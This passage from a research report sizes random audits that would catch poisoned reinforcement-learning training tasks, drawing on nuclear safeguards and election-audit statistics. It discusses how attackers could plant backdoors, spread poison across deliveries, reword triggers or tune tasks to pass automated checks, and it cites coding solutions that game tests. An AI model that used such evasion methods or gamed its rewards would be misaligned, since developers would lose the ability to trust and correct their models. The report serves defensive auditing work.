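where *N* is the number of items in the group and β is the accepted probability of detecting nothing. *D* is the smallest number of items from which a country could divert the target amount. It equals *M*/*x*, rounded up, where *M* is the target amount and *x* is the average amount of material in each item. With β in place of δ and *D* as the design count, this is the audit-share formula multiplied by *N*.

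Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019) worked through an example in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*. A storage pond holds 2,500 spent fuel assemblies, each with 96 fuel pins and 2 kilograms of plutonium. Someone who wants 8 kilograms has to empty at least four assemblies, so *D* is 4. For 90% detection, β is 0.1 and the formula gives

*n* = 2,500 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) = 1,095, rounded up.

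The inspectors would have to check 44% of the assemblies, because four is a very small number to look for.

The inspectors would need fewer checks if the diverter took less from each assembly. Removing half the pins from each would mean tampering with eight assemblies, and 626 checks would be enough. Removing one pin from each would mean tampering with 384, and 15 checks would be enough, but only if the inspectors' instrument could detect one missing pin. The quickest of the three instruments that Krieger and colleagues consider takes an experienced inspector three seconds but can detect only a completely empty assembly. The slowest takes about seven minutes and can detect the loss of one pin.

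Their plan therefore divides the 1,095 checks among the three instruments, with 380 for the slowest, 543 for the intermediate one and 172 for the quickest. This would take about 53 hours of measurement, which they call unrealistic. An attacker may have a similar choice between planting a few blatant tasks and planting a larger number of subtle ones. If so, a random sample would be more likely to include the subtle tasks, but an auditor would find them harder to recognise.

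Like the approximation for training tasks, the IAEA formula slightly overstates the required sample size. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact calculation reduces the sample by at most three items in any case relevant to safeguards. In the fuel-pond example, the formula gives 380 checks with the slowest instrument, but 379 are enough.

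More seriously, the formula treats every item in a group as containing the same amount of material. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when the amounts vary and the diverter empties as few items as possible. The number of items the diverter needs is then uncertain, and so is the right sample size. For instance, if three of the assemblies in the pond held 2.7 kilograms each, the diverter would need to empty only those three, and the sample required for a 90% chance of detection would rise from 1,095 to 1,340.

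Some poisoned tasks also affect the model more than others. An attacker who can identify unusually effective ones needs fewer of them, so an audit whose sample size assumes average effectiveness would be too small.

Nuclear inspectors have an official figure for the amount they are looking for, whereas auditors of training tasks have only a few experiments to go on, each with its own behaviour, model and training method. The IAEA also commonly uses detection probabilities below 95%, namely 20%, 50% and 90%. An auditor who accepts a 50% chance of finding at least one of 200 poisoned tasks would need to review only 0.35% of the training set.

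### Election audits

In an election audit, officials choose some precincts (local voting districts) at random and compare a hand count of the paper ballots with the electronic result. Someone who wants to change the winner has to tamper with enough precincts to overcome the margin of victory, and the sample should be large enough to include at least one of those precincts.

Aslam and colleagues estimate that number by assuming that a cheat would change at most 20% of the votes in any precinct, since a larger change would look suspicious. Moving 20% of the votes from one candidate to another changes the gap between them by 40% of that precinct's votes. If all precincts are the same size and the winner is ahead by a fraction *v* of all the votes, the cheat must have corrupted at least *v*/0.4 of the precincts. With 400 precincts and a margin of 1%, that is at least 2.5% of the precincts, or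 ten.

For ten corrupted precincts and 95% detection, the simple formula gives 400 × 25.9%, or 104 precincts after rounding up. Aslam and colleagues recommend a slightly sharper version, which in the notation used here is

*m* = (*N* − (*K* − 1)/2) × (1 − δ^(1/*K*)), rounded up.

It gives 103, which is also the exact answer. The rule that the sample should contain three corrupted precincts on average gives 120. An earlier paper, *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006), proposed *N* × (1 − exp(−3/*K*)), the simple formula for 95% detection with ln 20 rounded to 3.

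Because of these results, Aslam and colleagues criticised laws that require officials to check a fixed percentage of precincts, such as California's 1%. By their rule of three, a 1% sample is large enough only if at least 300 precincts are corrupt. In a close election with 400 precincts, ten corrupt ones may be enough to change the result, and a 1% sample of four precincts would usually miss them all. A developer who adopts a 1% spot check without first choosing a design count would make the same mistake.

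The comparison with elections is looser than the one with nuclear material, because the number of precincts a cheat must corrupt depends on the margin. In a second election with 800 precincts and the same 1% margin, the cheat has to corrupt 20 precincts instead of ten. That is the same fraction of the total, so the audit grows only from 103 precincts to about 110. A constant poison count is more like the 8 kilograms of plutonium, an amount that doesn't increase with the size of the store.

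Election audits offer a practical way to deal with concentrated poison. A proposed US law would have required officials to audit at least one precinct in every county. Aslam and colleagues suggest auditing one randomly chosen precinct per county, then sampling from the rest and making this second sample smaller to account for the first. They show that this adds very few audits when counties have similar numbers of precincts.

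Suppose a developer has 1,000 environments with 250 tasks each and wants a 95% chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned tasks. Sampling at random from the complete list takes 2,978 reviews. Under the election procedure, the auditor reviews one random task from every environment and then draws another 1,978 from the remainder, for the same total. If the poisoned tasks fill a single environment, the first 1,000 reviews are certain to find one. If 250 environments contain one poisoned task each, those reviews miss all of them 37% of the time, and the second sample reduces the overall chance of a miss to 5%.

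## How the audit share and workload change as the training set grows

Developers usually train each new model on a larger training set, and how much of it they must audit depends on how much poison an attacker now needs. If the required poison count stays constant, the auditor must review the same share of the larger set, so the number of reviews grows in proportion to the set. If the attacker instead needs a fixed fraction of the data, the old number of reviews is still enough and the share can fall.

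One formula covers both cases and everything between them. Suppose the smallest poison count that works grows as a power of the training-set size:

*K* = *c* × *N*^*a*.

With *a* = 0 the count is constant, and with *a* = 1 it is a fixed fraction of the data. One known poison count is enough to work out the constant *c*. When the audit share *f* is small, it is about ln(1/δ)/*K*, where δ is the allowed miss probability. Substituting for *K*, and multiplying by *N* to get the number of reviews *m*, we have

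*f* ≈ ln(1/δ) / (*c* × *N*^*a*)

*m* ≈ ln(1/δ) × *N*^(1 − *a*) / *c*.

When the training set grows tenfold, the share falls by a factor of 10^*a* and the number of reviews rises by a factor of 10^(1 − *a*).

### An audit plan that goes out of date

With a training set of 10,000 tasks and a design count of 250 poisoned tasks, an auditor who reviews about 118 tasks has a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned task. If the training set grows but the auditor still reviews only 118 tasks, and 250 poisoned tasks are still enough for the attacker, that chance falls to about 26% at 100,000 tasks and 3% at a million. The average number of poisoned tasks in the sample drops from about three to 0.3 and then to 0.03.

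A clean result would not alert the developer to the poisoning, because a sample of 118 tasks from the set of a million comes back clean 97% of the time when 250 tasks are poisoned and always when none are. For 118 reviews to have a 95% chance of finding a poisoned task in a set that size, an attacker would have to plant about 25,000, a hundred times the number the audit was designed to detect.

An audit needs about 1,190 reviews to restore 95% detection at 100,000 tasks, and about 11,900 at a million. If each review takes half an hour, the work grows from 59 hours to about 600 at 100,000 tasks and about 6,000 at a million, which is roughly three years for one full-time reviewer.

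If reviewing one task costs $50, reviewing 1.2% of the set adds about 60 cents per task, whatever the size of the set. That is small compared with the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted. Reviewing could be a much larger part of the budget for tasks that software generates cheaply.

### Why the share stays the same

The share of tasks an auditor must sample does not have to rise as the training set grows. In the example, the poison falls from one task in 40 to one in 4,000, so each review is a hundred times less likely to hit a poisoned task. But the same share of a set that is a hundred times larger contains a hundred times as many reviews, which offsets the lower chance per review.

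The exact share rises slightly, from 1.18% at 10,000 tasks to 1.19% at a million, because sampling without replacement helps the auditor a little more when the set is small. The share cannot exceed 1.192%, however large the set.

The share would rise noticeably only if the required poison count fell. A drop from 250 poisoned tasks to 125, for example, would double the share to 2.4%. The count could fall if the developer also moved to a larger model, since larger models were easier to poison in most of the supervised experiments. In reinforcement learning, however, Guo and colleagues found the larger Qwen models somewhat harder to poison.

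### If the required count grows slowly

The table starts from 250 poisoned tasks in 10,000 and compares four assumptions about how the count grows. The last column gives the chance that an audit sized under each assumption, sampling from a million tasks, includes at least one poisoned task if the count actually stayed at 250.

| Assumed growth of the poison count | Reviews at 10,000 | Reviews at 100,000 | Reviews at 1,000,000 | Share at 1,000,000 | Detection at 1,000,000 if the count is still 250 |
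|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (*a* = 0) | 118 | 1,190 | 11,910 | 1.19% | 95% |
| Fourth root (*a* = ¼) | 118 | 670 | 3,779 | 0.38% | 61% |
| Square root (*a* = ½) | 118 | 377 | 1,197 | 0.12% | 26% |
| Proportional (*a* = 1) | 118 | 119 | 119 | 0.012% | 3% |

Assuming a constant poison count is cautious, because if the count actually grows with the training set, the auditor only does some unnecessary reviews. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that the assumption is also nearly right. The GPT-3.5 results do not rule out a count that grows as the training set size to the power of about 0.13, but even then a tenfold larger set would take 7.4 times as many reviews.

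In the equation that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama experiments, the poison count grows even more slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the training-set size. For an 80% attack success rate, the equation gives a poison count of about 32 among 10,000 examples and, by extrapolation, 35 among a million. The share needed for 95% detection falls only from about 8.9% to 8.2%, and the number of reviews rises from about 890 to 82,500. Reviews grow by a factor of 93 while the data grows by a factor of 100, so an auditor loses little by treating the count as constant.

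### Attacks that do need a fraction

An attacker who wants to degrade a model overall, rather than plant a backdoor, has to compete with all the clean data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a chosen fraction of the pretraining tokens and compared each resulting model with a clean one of the same design trained on the same number of tokens. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was approximately a power of the poison fraction.

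Simple theory predicts that this power is two. Poison shifts the model's parameters in proportion to its share of the data, and near the best clean solution, a small shift raises the error by roughly the square of its size. Diluting the poison tenfold would then reduce the damage to about a hundredth. But Halder and colleagues measured a power that was not a whole number and that changed with model size and training time. They suggest that rare but influential examples in the data could explain this.

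Their experiments varied the poison fraction between matched models, which does not directly test whether damage depends on the fraction or the count. Still, general damage plausibly depends on the fraction, because every clean document counteracts it. If an attacker had to corrupt 1% of the tasks to do such damage, reviewing about 299 random tasks would give a 95% chance of finding a corrupted one in the sample, whatever the size of the set. A backdoor audit that samples 1.2% of the tasks reviews more than that once the set exceeds about 25,000 tasks, so in large sets it also covers this kind of attack.

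### Changes to the training recipe

The learning rate can affect the audit share more than the size of the training set does. In Souly and colleagues' GPT-3.5 experiments with 1,000 examples, the attack needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. The corresponding audit shares are 13.9%, or 138 reviews, and 3.3%, or 32 reviews. This is a fourfold difference for the same data, whereas by the Llama equation, a hundredfold increase in data changes the share by less than a tenth.

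An auditor who doesn't know the training recipe can therefore choose the wrong design count. Suppose the auditor plans for 90 poisoned examples and reviews a sample of 32, and the training team later raises the learning rate so that 20 poisoned examples are enough for the attack to work. If an attacker plants 20, the sample has only a 48% chance of including at least one of them. The developer would have to settle the learning rate before the audit, or size the audit for the most vulnerable recipe under consideration.

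No equivalent measurement exists for RLVR, where Guo and colleagues used a single learning rate. The number of passes through the data and the number of rollouts per task probably also matter.

### Task sets in recent training runs

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, lists 85,267 tasks for training agents: 50,275 web-search tasks, 24,667 software problems from public code repositories, 5,908 problems to solve by running code, and 4,417 general tasks in artificial environments. The count excludes the ordinary reasoning problems that DeepSeek used in the same stage of training.

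Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists about 320,000 agent tasks, of which 150,000 involve web search, 120,000 involve code and 50,000 are general. It also gives no total for single-turn problems such as mathematics.

The next table gives the number of reviews needed for 95% detection at design counts of 50, 200 and 1,000. Guo and colleagues used 200, and Pallakonda and colleagues needed roughly 1,000 in supervised fine-tuning.

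| Task set | Tasks | Design count 50 | Design count 200 | Design count 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, science tasks with poison | about 13,200 | 767 | 195 | 38 |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, agent tasks | 85,267 | 4,960 | 1,270 | 254 |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, agent tasks | about 320,000 | 18,600 | 4,760 | 956 |

The audit share is the same down each column, at 5.8%, 1.5% and 0.3%. The last row relies on a long extrapolation, because Xiaomi's set is about 24 times as large as the largest in which anyone has tested a backdoor in RLVR. If the required number of poisoned tasks grew with the fourth root of the training set's size, 200 in Guo and colleagues' science set would correspond to about 445 in Xiaomi's, and the audit would need 2,150 reviews instead of 4,760.

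The relevant training set may also be smaller than a company's total. Both companies first train specialist models on separate kinds of task and then use them to train a general model. An attacker could target just one specialist, such as the one Xiaomi trained on code. An auditor with a fixed number of reviews would need to know which specialist was the target to decide which tasks to review. If the auditor reviews a constant share instead, the division makes no difference, because reviewing 1.5% of every category protects each specialist equally.

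Auditors who want to inspect whole environments have less information. DeepSeek's 4,417 general tasks belong to 1,827 environments, an average of 2.4 tasks each. If every environment were of average size, 200 poisoned tasks would occupy at least 83 environments, and the auditor would have to open 64 environments, reading about 155 tasks, for a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. Sampling individual tasks would take only 65 reviews, but the reviewer would have to understand nearly as many environments as tasks. If the attacker needed only one poisoned environment, the auditor would have to open 1,736 of the 1,827 for the same chance of finding it.

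Xiaomi trained its coding agent across about 120,000 environments, apparently one for each code task. If 200 of them were poisoned, an audit would have to sample about 1,780 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Counting environments is less useful for web-search tasks, because DeepSeek's search agents use real search tools and tens of thousands of tasks share the same environment. An attacker supplying these tasks would have to put the poison in the questions or the checks.

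These training sets are likely to keep growing. Xiaomi's report argues that adding code tasks steadily improves coding ability. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of that model's post-training gains to larger, more varied and more verifiable tasks and environments, and none to new algorithms.

### What developers say about their checks

All three reports describe quality checks on training tasks, but their descriptions do not state what share of the tasks people review. We therefore cannot compare the shares calculated above with a developer's actual practice.

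Most of the checks test whether a task works. For *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek accepted a software environment only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none that had passed before. It kept a general task only if the model solved it at least once in 100 attempts. Xiaomi discarded terminal tasks that were too simple or had unreliable correctness judgments. A well-made poisoned task built around an ordinary problem with a correct answer, like those of Guo and colleagues, could pass all of these checks.

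The checks on coding tasks in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* come closer to an audit. Several AI agents attempt each task, and a separate agent then inspects the environment and the records of the attempts. It looks for factual errors, faults in the environment, mismatches between the task and its scoring, and ways to earn the reward by cheating. If a task fails inspection, a repair agent changes it and sends it back to be inspected again. The listed faults do not include backdoors, although some of the material comes from external partners and public code repositories. If an agent inspected every task for poison, the audit share would be 100%, but the result would depend on how often the agent recognised the poison it saw.

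DeepSeek also sampled tasks at random, but to measure their difficulty. It took 50 of the 4,417 general tasks in *DeepSeek-V3.2* and found that the model that had helped create them solved only 12%. If 200 of those 4,417 tasks had been poisoned, a sample of 50 would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one. If the 200 had been spread across all 85,267 agent tasks, a random sample of 50 from the full list would have had only an 11% chance.

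### Sets that arrive in batches

Developers may receive tasks over many months. Suppose a developer expects ten deliveries of 10,000 tasks and reviews a random 1.2% of each, or 120 tasks. If an attacker puts all 250 poisoned tasks into one delivery, the audit of that delivery has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the attacker puts 25 into every delivery, each audit has only a 26% chance, but the ten audits together again have a 95% chance.

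This holds for any other division too. If the first delivery contains *K*₁ poisoned tasks, the second *K*₂ and so on, and the auditor samples each delivery independently, the miss probabilities multiply:

*P*(miss) ≈ (1 − *f*)^*K*₁ × (1 − *f*)^*K*₂ × … = (1 − *f*)^(*K*₁ + *K*₂ + …) = (1 − *f*)^*K*.

Only the total matters, so the attacker gains nothing by concentrating the poison or spreading it out.

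If the auditor reads a fixed number of tasks per delivery, an attacker can lower the chance of detection by putting the poisoned tasks in a large delivery. With 100 tasks read each time, the share is 10% for a delivery of 1,000 but only 0.2% for one of 50,000. An attacker who puts all 250 poisoned tasks into the larger delivery escapes detection about 61% of the time. For a given total number of reviews, reading the same share of every delivery protects best against an attacker who knows the plan, because any unequal division leaves some delivery with a lower share. A developer who distrusts a supplier can add reviews of its deliveries but should not take them from other suppliers.

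The auditor does not need to know the final size of the training set. Once *k* poisoned tasks have arrived, the chance that the audits have missed all of them is about (1 − *f*)^*k*, however many clean tasks came with them. In the example with 25 poisoned tasks per delivery, the chance of detection reaches 78% after five deliveries and 95% once the attacker has planted all 250. If attacks needed to poison a fixed fraction of the set, the auditor would have to guess its final size to avoid reviewing too much at the start.

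In a very small delivery, such as one of 50 tasks, 1.2% is less than one task. The auditor can handle this by having software select each arriving task for review independently, with a probability of 1.2%. The miss probability is then exactly (1 − *f*)^*K*, as long as suppliers cannot predict the selection. Selection works best after any filtering and repair, because otherwise reviewers spend time on tasks that the developer later discards, and a repair agent may alter a task they have already approved.

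If the developer also trains on deliveries in the order they arrive, an attacker has some reason to put a little poison into every delivery, because spreading it may make the attack more effective. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama with a learning rate that fell steadily during training. Poison at the end was ineffective and poison at the beginning was mostly ineffective, but poison scattered throughout worked about as well as it did with a constant learning rate.

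A developer might want a 95% chance of detection for each delivery instead of 26%. With 25 poisoned tasks in each delivery, that would take about 1,130 reviews per delivery instead of 120. The extra work is unnecessary if the attack needs 250 tasks in total, but it may be worthwhile if training on each delivery starts before the next arrives and 25 tasks could do harm by themselves.

Developers can also audit a set again when they reuse it. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, each new training run on a task gives fresh evidence of its quality. If each random sample has a 95% chance of including poison, drawing a new one before a second run raises the chance that at least one sample includes it to 99.75%. By the second audit, however, the first model has already trained on the poisoned tasks. DeepSeek starts successive runs from models that it merges from earlier ones, so removing the tasks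 before the second run might not remove the backdoor.

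## Missed poison, false alarms and what one discovery achieves

The audit shares worked out so far assume that reviewers recognise every poisoned task they read. Suppose they recognise each one only with probability *s*, the reviewer sensitivity. An audit that samples a share *f* of the tasks then finds a particular poisoned task with probability *fs*. If reviewers' misses are independent of one another, the chance of finding at least one of *K* poisoned tasks is

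*P*(detection) ≈ 1 − (1 − *fs*)^*K*.

Setting the miss probability equal to δ and solving for the audit share gives

*f* = (1 − δ^(1/*K*)) / *s*,

which is the earlier share divided by *s*. With 250 poisoned tasks and a sensitivity of 0.3, the share for 95% detection rises from 1.2% to about 4%. In a set of a million tasks, that means about 39,700 reviews instead of 11,900. An auditor who kept to 1.2% would have only a 59% chance of finding any poison.

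| Reviewer sensitivity *s* | Share for 95% detection, *K* = 50 | Share for 95% detection, *K* = 200 | Share for 95% detection, *K* = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 11.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 19.4% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.1 | 58.2% | 14.9% | 11.9% |
| 0.05 | not achievable | 29.7% | 23.8% |

With 50 poisoned tasks and a sensitivity of 0.05, even reading the whole training set gives only a 92% chance of detection.

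Giving every sampled task to two reviewers is a poor way to make up for low sensitivity. Two independent reviewers who each have a sensitivity of 0.3 together recognise 51% of the poisoned tasks they read, less than twice the 30% that one reviewer recognises. The developer detects more poison in the same working hours by having the second reviewer read new tasks.

### When reviewers share a blind spot

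The formula treats each poisoned task as a fresh 30% chance of recognition. But an attacker who makes 250 tasks by one method may well make them all hard to recognise for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that reviewers cannot recognise this kind of poison at all, and that otherwise they recognise 60% of the poisoned tasks they read. Their average sensitivity is still 0.3, but now

*P*(detection) ≈ 0.5 × (1 − (1 − 0.6*f*)^*K*).

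The 4% audit has just under a 50% chance of finding some of the 250 poisoned tasks, instead of the 95% it should have had. Reading every task would not raise the chance above 50%.

A different kind of review might help where a larger sample does not. Running the environments, for example, might expose manipulation like that in Rathbun and colleagues' simulators.

Past reviews make it difficult to tell how often reviewers miss the same flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined a benchmark of 500 programming problems. Three experts had independently reviewed each problem in 2024, when the set was cut from 1,699 candidates. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that one of its models did not consistently solve. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems that the three earlier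 reviewers had let through.

The experts may have tended to miss the same flaws, but chance could also explain the result. If all 1,199 rejected problems were flawed and one objection was enough to reject a problem, experts who each independently missed 40% of flaws would have let through about 82 more flawed problems.

Agreement between reviewers doesn't show that they are accurate either. For *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI check 2,001 programming tasks for faulty tests. The two companies' models largely flagged the same tasks, with an agreement score of 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They could agree because both are accurate or because both miss the same faults.

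### A weak check on every task

Software can check every task, though it may detect little of the poison. Suppose an automated check flags 5% of poisoned tasks and its misses are independent. The chance that it flags none of 250 poisoned tasks is 0.95^250, or about one in 370,000. An auditor whose reviewers never miss poison would have to sample 5% of the training set to do as well.

If the check also flags 1% of clean tasks, it produces about 10,000 false flags in a set of a million, along with 12 or 13 true ones, so only about one flag in 800 is real. With a constant poison count, the share of flags that are real falls as the training set grows, because only the false flags increase. In a set of 10,000 tasks, the same check would raise about 100 false flags, and one flag in nine would be real.

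Even so, the flags are a good guide to which tasks people should read. Reading the 10,000 flagged tasks is slightly less work than reading the 11,900 in the random audit, and they include 12 or 13 poisoned tasks, compared with an average of three in the random audit. If human reviewers recognise 30% of poisoned tasks, independently of what the software catches, they have a 98% chance of finding at least one among the flagged tasks, compared with 53% among 10,000 tasks drawn at random.

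The improvement comes entirely from the check flagging poisoned tasks five times as often as clean ones. If it flagged 5% of both, the flagged tasks would be no better than a random sample of the same size.

Independence is a strong assumption about software, which applies the same rules to every task. An attacker who obtains the check, or builds something similar, can rewrite the poisoned tasks until all 250 pass. The attacker cannot rewrite tasks to avoid a random draw made after delivery, so a developer who uses an automated check still has good reason to sample some of the tasks it passes.

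### Ordinary defects

A reviewer who notices something wrong with a poisoned task may take it for an honest mistake. If 250 of a million tasks are poisoned, an audit needs to sample about 11,900 tasks to have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned task. On average, that sample would contain about three. If 30% of all tasks have ordinary flaws, it would also contain nearly 3,600 tasks with such flaws.

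OpenAI's two audits suggest that 30% is realistic for programming tasks. Of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems it audited, 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation, and 18.8% had tests for features that were not in the problem description. In one case the tests imported a function by a name that nobody could have known from the description. In total, 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) were flawed. OpenAI chose these problems because a model often failed them, so that rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of its 500 problems.

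OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, confirming 200 as broken. Engineers working in groups of five confirmed 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken overall. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an independent audit in which 15% to 24% of the cases were judged unsolvable.

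Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. This flaw matters most here because it rewards the wrong behaviour, which makes it closer to poison than an overly strict test is. Two careful reviews of the same tasks disagreed on how common it was. The engineers considered it the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with only 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

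Both of these are benchmarks for measuring models, but audits of training tasks have found similar problems. Zhang, Xu and colleagues studied SWE-Gym, a public set of programming tasks for reinforcement learning. When a model flagged a test as too strict, an AI agent wrote an alternative solution that followed the task description, and the test counted as faulty only if it rejected that solution. By this standard, 55% of the 2,001 tasks had a test that rejected correct work. That figure may be somewhat high, since two of the researchers, who did not see the models' verdicts, both agreed with only 33 of the 45 flags they checked.

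*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,861 tasks from three other training sets. Every task had already passed an automatic check that the known solution works. An AI agent wrote plausible but wrong solutions and ran them through the tests. In 30% of the tasks, a wrong solution earned the full reward.

That figure measures what the tests would let through if a model tried it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) looked instead at solutions that developers had selected for passing the tests and then used to fine-tune open coding agents. AI models judged that 6.9% of the 873 solutions that differed from the reference solution in one dataset were wrong, as were 5.4% of 485 in another. The 6.9% figure ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how Rajan combined two models' verdicts.

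One of the wrong solutions was a login service that no longer checked for an encrypted connection and a valid signature. Another detected the random numbers in the test and looked up the answers in a prepared table. A reviewer searching for sabotage would have good reason to suspect both, although nothing suggests that anyone planted them.

If each investigation took two hours, investigating all 3,600 flawed tasks as possible attacks would take about 7,200 hours, more than the 6,000 or so that the audit itself takes at half an hour per task. If reviewers treat every flaw as a routine defect, they may repair or discard three poisoned tasks without realising that there are 247 more. A repair may not remove the poison, because someone who corrects a faulty test has no reason to delete an odd phrase from the prompt. Reviewer sensitivity therefore has to mean the chance that a reviewer recognises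 a poisoned task as poisoned, not just as faulty.

Developers can't avoid the problem by discarding tasks that the model never solves. In a sample of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, this filter would have removed 40% of the flawed ones, but those accounted for only 4% of the training signal from flawed tasks. Under GRPO, the tasks that influence the model are those it sometimes solves, so the filter would also leave in the poisoned tasks that do the damage.

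Reviewing tasks can improve training even if no one is attacking, which may help justify auditing them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 audited tasks and, separately, on 512 original tasks of similar difficulty. The model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two benchmarks, averaged over three training runs.

### Detection and removal

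An audit can be very likely to detect poison and still remove hardly any of it. If the developer deletes only the tasks that reviewers recognise, the audit removes *fsK* poisoned tasks on average and leaves (1 − *fs*)*K*. In the standard example with 250 poisoned tasks, an audit with a 95% chance of detecting poison removes about three.

Suppose an attack works with 250 poisoned tasks and fails with 100, as was the case for documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. Reducing the count from 250 to 100 requires *fs* to be at least 0.6, so perfect reviewers would have to read 60% of the training set. Reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.3 could not reach 100, because they would leave 175 poisoned tasks even after reading everything. An attacker who expected the developer to remove 60% of the poison could plant 625 tasks and still have 250 left.

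Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested what happens to image classifiers when a developer inspects a random part of the training data and finds only some of the poison. In one experiment, 500 of the training images carried a small patch and a false label. Goel and colleagues deleted a random share of the 500 and trained a model from scratch on the remaining data. The backdoor was as strong as before unless they had deleted at least 80% of the poisoned images. They found a similar pattern when only 0.2% of the training data was poisoned.

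We would expect this if the poison count is constant, because removing some of the poison does nothing until fewer poisoned examples remain than the attack needs. *Potion* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, likewise notes that retraining fails because the undiscovered examples reintroduce the backdoor.

One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did work with much less information. It shrinks the model parameters that matter far more to the known poisoned examples than to the remaining data. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, it removed the backdoor when they had identified only 10% of the poisoned images. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary images by about nine percentage points on one dataset and three on another, and it failed completely against a different attack that swapped labels between two categories. For 250 poisoned tasks, 10% would be 25, about eight times as many as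 a 95% audit usually finds. Relying on this method for a language model would be risky.

### Searching for the rest

A small audit therefore protects the developer only if finding one poisoned task leads to the rest. The developer could search the whole training set for tasks that share something with the known one, such as a supplier, a prompt template, an unusual phrase or a piece of verifier code.

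How well this works depends on the attack. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the trigger was a long set of instructions, so a developer who recognised it in one prompt could search the others for the same text. If the attacker had reworded it each time, an exact-text search would miss many of the poisoned prompts. A backdoor triggered by input length might leave no text to search for. No published study appears to have measured how much of the remaining poison a developer would find by comparing templates or verifier code.

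There is more evidence on a different approach, which traces bad behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, started from one input that a poisoned model had misclassified. Their method groups the training examples by their effect on the model's parameters. If tests show that the model would still make the mistake without a given group, the method sets that group aside as clean. After several rounds, mostly poisoned examples are left.

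Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, the method found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples, and at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. If it worked equally well on the 247 poisoned tasks that a 95% audit leaves behind, about eight would remain, which is fewer than ten, the smallest count reported for any of the language-model attacks described earlier.

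*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports weaker results for the same method when the training data is unbalanced. Shan and colleagues also tried influence functions, a standard way of estimating how much each training example contributed to a prediction. These identified less than 69% of the poison in a small image dataset, and for a larger one the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

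For language models, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested several tracing methods on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 250 of them poisoned. Given a prompt that triggered the backdoor, the best method identified the poisoned examples with almost no errors. Methods that compare gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were very similar.

In that experiment, one example in 20 was poisoned, compared with one in 4,000 when 250 tasks in a million are poisoned. A method that wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean examples would make about five errors in the small set and 1,000 in the large one. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) describes a method that works well with very few poisoned examples, but its precision fell sharply once it had found more than a certain share of them. The last few poisoned tasks may therefore take the most work to find.

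*Under the Influence* (2026) also cautions that an example can get a high influence score because it shares an incidental feature with the behaviour under investigation.

All these tracing methods need a trained model that already misbehaves and an input that makes it do so. An auditor who finds a poisoned task before training has neither. If reviewers have worked out the trigger, the developer could train a small model on the suspect tasks and try the trigger on it. Goel and colleagues point out that, in theory, it may be impossible to infer the remaining poison from a few well-disguised examples. A 95% audit typically finds only about three poisoned examples.

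The developer can avoid this difficulty by keeping records of where each task came from, because it can act on them without understanding the poison. Shan and colleagues suggest using such records to identify an unreliable supplier or a breach in the data pipeline. Suppose 50 suppliers each provide 20,000 of the million tasks, and all 250 poisoned tasks come from one of them. After confirming a single poisoned task, the developer can remove all the poison by discarding that supplier's tasks, which make up 2% of the training set.

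An attacker with access to several suppliers can weaken this response. If five suppliers each deliver 50 poisoned tasks, a 1.2% audit with perfect reviewers still has a 95% chance of finding some poison, but only a 45% chance of catching any given supplier. Rejecting only the suppliers caught would leave 137 poisoned tasks on average. To have a 95% chance of catching all five, the auditor would have to read about 8.8% of every delivery. The auditor could read less by starting at 1.2% and expanding the audit only after the first discovery, but an attack that the first audit missed would still go through.

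Wrongly rejecting a whole delivery is also expensive. Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted $200 to $2,000 per task, which makes 20,000 tasks worth $4 million to $40 million. If a reviewer mistakes an ordinary defect for sabotage, the developer could lose that much and an honest supplier could lose its contract.
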